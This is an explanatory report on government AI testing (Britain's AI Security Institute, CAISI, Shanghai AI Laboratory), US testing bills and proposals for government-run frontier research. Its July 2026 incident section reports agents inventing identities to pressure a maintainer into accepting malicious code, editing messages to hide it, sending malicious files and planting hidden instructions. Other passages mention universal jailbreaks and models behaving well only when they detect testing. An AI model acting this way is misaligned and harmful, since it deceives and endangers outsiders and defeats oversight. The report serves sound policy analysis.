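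The NSA is skilled at codebreaking because of its work as a spy agency, and it benefits when foreign governments use weak cryptography. In 2013, leaked documents indicated that it had tried to weaken encryption standards. NIST later withdrew a random number generator that many cryptographers suspected the NSA of rigging. An agency in this position may be tempted to keep a new weakness secret for a while, and a small research team coordinating closely with it would give it the first look at each weakness the team found.

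In this case the NSA warned people about the weaknesses instead of keeping them secret, and did so sooner than the companies had expected. It deserves credit for that, although it could not have kept the secret for long when at least two companies already knew. The companies had also told CAISI, which is not an intelligence agency. CAISI would probably need the NSA's help to judge a discovery like this, but if companies always report to both, the NSA cannot quietly keep a discovery for its own use.

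## Government AI laboratories in Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI but has several times the funding and covers a wider range of subjects. Nearly all the leading models it tests come from American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory builds large models and also studies their dangers. Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model, although China has a separate regulator that can.

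### A research laboratory inside a ministry

In 2023 the British government set up a task force on frontier AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, while hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park where leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A ministerial statement that month, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), called national security a key pillar of the government's plans.

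The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its *About* page gives its funding as £66 million a year and its technical staff as more than 100. The staff have priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) sets aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year.

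Civil service rules could easily have kept the institute from hiring AI researchers, who expect to start a job about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring and can exempt appointments from open competition. The commission began approving whole classes of specialist job at the institute in advance, on condition that candidates passed several technical and behavioral interviews and that the institute reported how it used the exemption. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangement, which the commission has since offered to other organizations.

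The AI Security Institute also pays more than the ordinary civil service scales allow. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement for its cyber team, offers £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, an ordinary base salary of £76,475 comes with a "technical allowance" of £68,525. AI companies still pay more, but Britain has gained this freedom over pay within the civil service, while the United States usually has to hire through an outside contractor to get it.

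### What the institute has found

By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its best-known results are about hacking. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that CAISI also tested. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. British and American testers gave Kimi K3 a similar test three months later.

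Such scores depend on how much computing the tester pays for. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). This is a problem for any government laboratory that has to test many models quickly on a fixed budget. CAISI, for example, limited the length of its GLM-5.2 tests.

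The institute has also tested whether companies' safeguards work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported a universal jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question, for every system the institute had examined. But the time its experts needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This is good evidence that some safeguards had improved, though an attacker could still have broken the stronger ones within a day.

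The institute studies political persuasion as well as weapons. For a study published in *Science* in December 2025, institute researchers and academics had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models, and measured how far the participants' opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company has little commercial reason to run an experiment like this, and CAISI would be unlikely to run one because its remit is narrower.

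The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It found that these models trailed the leading closed models on cyber tasks by six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap then narrowed to four to seven months for GLM-5.2. If Britain lost its early access to closed models, it might have to wait roughly that long to study comparable abilities in an open-weight model.

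### The incident of July 2026

The institute made its most alarming discovery in a test that it had not contained properly. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs altogether. The testers had switched off the companies' filters against hacking and given the models internet access to download tools.

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They soon found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

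The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, lists 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, the Claude agent researched a project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages so that they looked harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent people files containing malicious code and left hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

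The unauthorized actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, nine of which must have been Mythos 5 runs. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, so it took unauthorized actions in about one in five. That figure can't be treated as a general rate, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to finish the task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe they could not finish it by the intended route. But agents also used deception in some runs where they had what they needed. The institute could not tell when the agents understood that the people they were dealing with were real.

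Before publishing, the institute told GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had approached. The institute also contacted others who were affected. It is investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the British case separately from those the company had disclosed itself, in which a configuration mistake had connected its models to the internet.

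The institute deserves credit for its openness. It found no evidence of real harm, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. But "controlled evaluation" is too favorable a description of the episode. The activity began on July 25 and went unnoticed for three days because no system was monitoring the agents as they worked. A volunteer's judgment stopped the malicious code. Like the laboratories that sent out live anthrax, the institute exposed outsiders to a danger it was supposed to be studying, although this time its own staff discovered the mistake. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

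### Why companies show Britain their models

British law doesn't require developers to submit anything, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements, which DSIT says are in place with the major frontier developers. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

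Companies share models with the institute partly because they had made a public promise at Bletchley Park, and Britain had a team ready to take it up before most other governments did. The institute is also useful to them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Several of its leaders had worked at the companies, including Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who once led OpenAI's governance team. The backgrounds of its chief scientist and research director include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. A company that shares a model can therefore get advice from people who understand both its technology and the state's security concerns, at little risk of punishment.

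These same arrangements make the institute weak if a company ignores its advice. Anneliese Dodds, a member of Parliament, complained in a debate that its analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images (Hansard). Earlier in the debate, a minister pointed out that other laws apply to AI once people are using it. Both points are fair, but sexualized images are outside the institute's main subjects, so the case is better evidence that the institute lacks power than that its tests are poor.

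### Would access survive an unwelcome finding?

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 a month after the institute published its incident report and, for the first time, did not give the British testers a model it was releasing. Pressure from Washington explains the decision better than the report does, although the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic limited the model to a set of American organizations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

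On September 24, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which the companies had launched on September 22 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute had tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release early that month, so either American agencies had already tested it or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

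The White House reversed itself 17 days after the *Politico* story. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri rightly conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. A British law compelling access might not have helped much, because an American company would probably obey its own government if the two governments disagreed.

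The institute and Anthropic have also disagreed in public about follow-up work on the incident. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model. They differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any laboratory's examination.

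Anthropic's relationship with the institute has therefore survived one embarrassing finding and an argument about what it meant. But the finding embarrassed the institute too, and did not publicly block a product release. A harder case would arise if the institute reported, shortly before a planned launch, that a company's most valuable model was unsafe to sell. The company could fix the problem, as Anthropic did when testers broke its biological safeguards, or dispute the result and launch anyway. It could also send its next model to the institute late. No such dispute has become public, so the institute's good record is weak evidence of how one would end.

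### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. It develops the Intern family of models and publishes the weights of many of them. The family includes Intern-S1, a model for scientific work released in July 2025. The laboratory's safety researchers have colleagues on site who train models, whereas British testers have to ask companies for access to unreleased models.

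The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that the safety of AI should improve at about the same pace as its ability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal on a graph with ability on one axis and safety on the other. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, an attempt to turn this idea into rules for developers.

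The framework asks where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. Developers then compare the answers with two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger that nobody should accept. The results put the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- |
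| Green | Deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Suspend deployment, development or both |

The same month, the laboratory applied the framework to recent Chinese and foreign models in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. No model crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception or for copying themselves. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons, and said they needed a more detailed study to be sure.

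An update in February 2026 concentrated on agents. It added harder cyber scenarios, tests of whether agents became less safe as they built up their own memories and tools, and proposals for reducing the risks. The original verdict on cyberattacks now looks outdated, given what the British institute saw Mythos Preview do only nine months later. The Shanghai researchers could not have tested a model that did not exist, but new models limit how long anyone can rely on a green rating.

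### China's filing rules

Interim measures that took effect in China in August 2023 require providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company that meets the laboratory's framework must still do both before it can lawfully launch a public chatbot. The regulator's local office examines the application before the national office does. In practice the filing works much like a license, and 302 services had completed it by the end of 2024.

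Under technical guidelines issued in February 2024, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and infringing privacy. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. The last requirement prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

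These tests mainly cover what a chatbot says to the public. A model could pass them and still be capable of breaking into a company's network. The 2023 measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment, where the July breakout at OpenAI began. China has a stronger check at launch than British or American law provides, but this check does not reveal the dangers that most concern the British institute any sooner.

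The regulator, not Shanghai AI Laboratory, decides which models to clear. The laboratory had to file too, and one of its Intern models was in the first group cleared, in August 2023. Its research can influence officials and the people who write standards, but the filing rules do not require providers to place their models in its green, yellow or red zones. A company would not lose its filing solely for ignoring a yellow rating.

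### Independence, access and power

The British institute has the better claim to independence, because it doesn't sell or train models that compete with those it tests. Its parent department, DSIT, is less detached. It also wants to attract AI data centers, has a unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies, and has a partnership with Google Cloud to train up to 100,000 civil servants. Other officials there would not welcome a finding that discouraged investment, though DSIT has far less at stake in any one model than the Atomic Energy Commission had in its reactors.

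The Shanghai laboratory has a more direct conflict of interest, since it has reason to want its own models to look safe. It also depends on a state that treats AI as a national priority and restricts what people can publish. Releasing model weights partly makes up for this, because researchers abroad can repeat tests on the Intern models without needing the laboratory's permission.

The Shanghai researchers can follow a model from the first day of training, but only if their own laboratory is building it. The British testers see unreleased models from several of the world's leading companies, but usually late in development and only while the companies and the US government allow it. To follow other organizations' models from the start of training, a laboratory would need standing access to their work in progress, which neither government has secured.

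Shanghai AI Laboratory can hold back its own models but has no authority over anyone else's, and the British institute can only advise. China's internet regulator can keep a service from the public, so a serious warning from the Shanghai laboratory could in principle lead the regulator to block a release, if its officials chose to act on it. The British government would have to find the power to do this in some other law, and the company might already have released the model from California.

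## Bills in Congress that would give government testers legal powers

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute see only the closed models that companies agree to show them, and neither can stop a release. Two proposals in the US Congress would give government testers more power. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to take part in tests run by the Energy Department. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave most testing to private organizations. None of the four had become law by early December 2026.

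### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 2 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the threshold.

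The developer of such a model would have to join the department's testing program. On request, it would have to hand over the model's code, weights and training data, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. These duties would begin when the developer took steps to start a training run. CAISI gets much less under its agreements. With the weights, the department could run an American model on its own computers for as long as it liked, as CAISI does with Chinese models.

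A developer that refused, or released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum. At the minimum, a year of refusal would cost $365 million, which a company planning computers worth many billions could afford.

The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up the program. Its staff would run classified tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and report the results to each developer. They would also estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, deception of the model's operators, use as a weapon by an enemy and threats to critical infrastructure, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets.

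Some of these definitions are too broad to be much use. Loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that wrote six sentences when told to write five would qualify. The computing threshold is too narrow, because a dangerous model could fall below it as training methods improve. The secretary could change the definition only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the new one.

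### No passing score

The bill would let a company release a model if it is taking part in the program and has supplied what the department requested. It sets no passing score and does not state that the tests must be finished first, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that the testers considered dangerous. The secretary might argue that taking part includes waiting for the results, but a court could disagree. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a stricter requirement than the text contains, reporting that developers would have to submit models for testing before putting them on the market.

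The ban on release without compliance also does not cover internal deployment, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. The department could still demand the weights of a model that only employees were using. It would have more access to internal models than any government has now, but no power to stop a company from using them.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on an independent blog, notes that the bill provides no new funding. The bill also sets no rules for protecting the model weights that the department would collect. The weights from every leading American company could end up in one department, where a single well-placed spy might be able to copy them all.

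### Planning for superintelligence

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, it can match or exceed human thinking at most tasks, and it might be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach this point. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would draw up options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The department would only propose these options, and Congress would need to pass another law to carry them out.

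Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight and update the recommendation every year. The recommendation would have to address standards, licensing, automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and whether the country needed a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, welcomed this planning in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. But it objected that watching American developers is not enough, because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and it wanted the bill to promote international coordination.

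The Energy Department has become harder to defend as the choice since the senators introduced the bill. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission two months later, and the department now relies on several of the companies it would be testing. The department also already runs the national laboratories, which makes it a likely owner of any nationalized AI project, so it would be advising Congress on its own expansion.

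### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. They released the text on December 2 as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill.

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. A company whose agents broke into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, might have to compensate the victim.

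Testing before internal use would be a large change from CAISI's present work. An evaluator inside the company could see how employees were using a model, which CAISI's tests can't show. But evaluators who work beside the developers every day may come to share their assumptions, or hope the company will hire them at several times their current pay.

The bill would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could require a certain level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

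CAISI could use its own ability scores to set limits on capabilities. A limit of 200 points a year, for example, would let a model's odds of solving a problem roughly triple every year. Such limits would be hard to enforce, because a developer often can't tell how capable a model will be until it has trained it, and so could exceed the limit before anyone measured the result. Limits on computing power are easier to check in advance, but a company could stay within them and still make rapid progress through better algorithms.

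The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If it became law on January 1, 2027, they would start in July 2028, two years after the companies' employees warned that fully automated AI research was close. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law, but until the other measures started, the secretary would have no evaluators inside the companies to find out which models were dangerous.

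Some delay is unavoidable, since CAISI is small and would have to hire evaluators and write standards. But the evaluators could begin observing before the standards were finished, and what they learned would probably improve the standards.

### Private verifiers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three newer bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent verification organizations would test models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones.

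The original *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, shows in more detail how private verification could work. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it counted later substantial modifications along with the original training run, so a company could not avoid the law by splitting its training into stages. Companies' duties then depended on how much they and their affiliates had spent on developing AI over the previous 36 months:

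- Every frontier developer had to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer also needed an outside body to certify that it was following the safety framework it had chosen. That body had to show only basic competence.
- A very large developer needed a licensed verification organization to judge whether its safety practices were adequate.

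Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, explains that a company that faithfully followed a weak plan could pass the check for large developers but should fail the one for very large developers. The July bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would have covered work inside a company, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban does not cover.

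### One model under four bills

Suppose a very large developer starts training a model in January, its employees begin using the model in May, and the developer plans to release it in August. The model has learned to get around the limits on what its agents can reach, and a skilled tester could discover this in April by examining an unfinished version. The table assumes that each law is fully in force and uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

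| Bill | Where someone would probably first see the danger | Who could stop the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | In the Energy Department's tests in April, if it asked for the unfinished model | Nobody, if the developer cooperated |
| SAFE AI | In the embedded evaluators' tests, before employees start using the model in May | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR | In a private verifier's tests before the August release | The Commerce regulator, by refusing approval |
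| FRONTIER | In a verifier's review of the company's practices, or in an incident report after May | The Commerce Secretary, if the risk was imminent and catastrophic |

The SAFE AI Act does best here because the tests happen before anyone relies on the model. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the department might find the problem just as early but could only warn the developer and Congress. Approval under the MONITOR Act would come too late to prevent a breakout in May or June, although a verifier with access to the model might notice the problem earlier.

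The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could stop work at any stage, but only if someone recognized the emergency. A model that has bypassed its limits but not yet harmed anyone may not seem to pose an imminent catastrophe, and the company would have reasons to argue that it doesn't.

### Government testers or private verifiers

Government testers have an advantage when a test requires classified information. A private verifier could obtain security clearances for its staff, as the contractors that run the national laboratories do, but few firms could pay for the secure buildings and accept the delay. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow both government and outside testing, since the department would arrange classified assessments by outside bodies where feasible.

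A government agency is also supposed to answer to the public. Congress can question its officials and send in auditors, whereas a private firm's report may belong to the client who paid for it. This advantage is smaller in practice, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not require the department to publish anything about its tests, and in June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports. The government would find it harder to silence a private verifier, though it could still pressure one that needed a government license.

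Private verifiers could offer salaries that CAISI can't, and several of them could try different methods instead of waiting for one agency to approve each change. Competition might also make them faster, because a developer could leave a verifier that took too long.

But a developer could leave a strict verifier for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, and argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent. The small number of customers seriously weakens the case for competition, because a verifier that offended one of the five would lose up to a fifth of its possible business. Congress could reduce the problem by having the regulator assign verifiers to companies and collect the fees.

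Both routes face a shortage of good tests. The institute objected that the outside audits in OpenAI's plan depended on evaluation methods nobody had yet developed. Private firms with well-paid staff might develop these methods sooner, but a government tester would have less reason to settle for easy tests.

### Industry's alternative

In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

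Under the draft, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would still want to keep their clients, as would the auditors under the September accord. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. That criticism is plausible. In June the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline, without having to show publicly that anyone was in imminent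 danger. Anthropic has good reason to want clearer limits on that power. But pre-release tests, which usually show what a model can do, can rarely show that a particular disaster is imminent.

Others object to any mandatory program. Chemical Facility Security News argued that fining companies for withholding information would effectively turn the Energy Department's program into regulation, and that it was certain to grow. The bill's sponsors are fairly open about this, since they ask the department to recommend licensing requirements. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Two weeks before he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax and wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

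*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal responded to such resistance in a letter to congressional leaders. They wrote that swarms of agents had broken into public websites and systems, that this removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act make a similar argument in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs said no industry gets to police itself. The sponsors promise due process to companies worried about arbitrary shutdowns and say the emergency power is limited to serious and immediate danger. Maloy said the companies would get clear rules.

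### What safety groups want

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before internal and external deployment. They also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The SAFE AI Act, published two months later, meets most of these demands. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place but lacks binding standards, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would only have the Energy Department recommend some.

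Safety groups also want the public to see the results. In a separate statement of principles, ARI called for testing to continue after release and for developers to publish information about it. The classified program in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do little to meet that goal unless the department published summaries.

Supporters of the original FRONTIER Act worried more about burdening small companies. One of them, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argued that basing the rules on research spending would let smaller developers keep building new technology. A spending threshold protects those developers, but a company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model would face the lightest checks.

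### Prospects in Congress

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no further action as of June 2026, and in September the two senators were still pressing for a vote. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none had reached the floor.

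The FRONTIER Act has lost its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, at least for now. He had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Trahan agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, their July bill still overrode state laws in three areas. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

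That left the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three newer proposals with a Republican backer in early December, and its sponsors had not yet introduced it. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors of all four will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the House floor. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that passed.

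## Proposals to carry out frontier AI research inside government facilities

All four bills would leave AI research in companies' own buildings and data centers. Some people instead propose moving the most dangerous work into government-secured facilities, so that officials are present when a danger first appears. Their proposals range from lending companies a sealed data center to merging all frontier development into one project.

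### Hammond's secure data centers

In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called for a government project modeled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) sorts AI work into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work, such as building products on existing models, without interference. To train a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in government-owned data centers that are "air-gapped", or disconnected from outside networks.

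The researchers would stay on their companies' payrolls and work under officials from the Energy Department or a civilian agency such as NIST. The government would own the buildings and computers, but Hammond does not say who would own the models. He also sets no rule for halting a training run. He hopes that studying dangerous models might produce solid grounds for shutting the work down altogether.

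Hammond wanted the government to train models larger than any company could justify commercially, so that officials would learn what such models could do years before anyone sold them. This depended on the government outspending companies. GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million to train, while the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money. The government's spending advantage has since disappeared. By 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a single computer that would cost $100 billion, far more than the several billion Hammond had suggested would be enough for his whole project.

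Hammond compares the riskiest tier to gain-of-function research, and his plan has the same drawback, since the government would learn about a danger by creating it. He accepts that the project might accidentally produce a superintelligence but would rather find out under controlled conditions. That is a good argument if companies are about to build the same model anyway, but a much weaker one if the government builds it years before anyone else, as he proposed.

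The government would also have to decide which training runs belong in the facility. Hammond suggests a computing power threshold, which officials could lower as training became more efficient. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many such thresholds failed to cover reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Under Hammond's plan, a company might therefore do the decisive part of the work outside the facility without crossing the threshold. Ball would regulate the whole company instead of individual models.

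### A single national project

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out safety rules for a US government takeover of advanced AI development, without taking a position on whether it should happen. One possible route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and control the supply of scarce goods. The government could in effect end private frontier training, without nationalizing any company, by reserving enough computing power for its own project. Experts dispute whether this would work.

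Many of the researchers would be contractors or people drafted from AI companies. The contracts would determine who owned the results. Companies usually own the inventions they make under defense contracts and license them to the government, but a government that wanted sole control of advanced AI would probably demand more than a license.

Her rules for an emergency halt are much more detailed than Hammond's:

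1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can have a designated colleague stop the training run. That colleague stays away from the model, so that it cannot talk them out of acting.
2. Within about an hour, the person who raised the alarm explains it to the project's internal auditors and a team that monitors risk.
3. If the threat seems credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior official within a few more hours.
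4. The board decides whether training can resume.

The President could also order a halt. In addition, the project would stop at four fixed points: before the main training run, after it, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or computing power. At each point, the technical teams would have to show the board, with evidence, that it was safe to continue. The board would need more than a simple majority to approve this.

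The board would consist of civilian experts, and Congress would make its decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse bases it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in the late 1980s to oversee the Energy Department's weapons sites. The department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, so the AI board would be considerably stronger.

She concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she concludes that the project would probably have to pause. But a government would most likely start such a project to beat China, and would then have a strong reason to relax the rules that kept stopping it.

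### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies train frontier models together. He bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies help pay for an American-led project and receive limited access in return. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The companies would supply most of the expertise and could profit from the results. American security agencies would guard the computers, which would be in the United States. Members could use the finished models through a central service, or licensed organizations in each country could receive the weights, much as power stations receive uranium from an enrichment plant.

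Belfield does not set a fixed trigger for a halt. He expects Washington to make the main decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or withdraw. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it. These chips would give the partners a real veto, but engineers still have to develop them.

He ranks the partnership against the alternatives, with 1 as the best:

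| Property | Private companies | One national project | Allied partnership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful about safety | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

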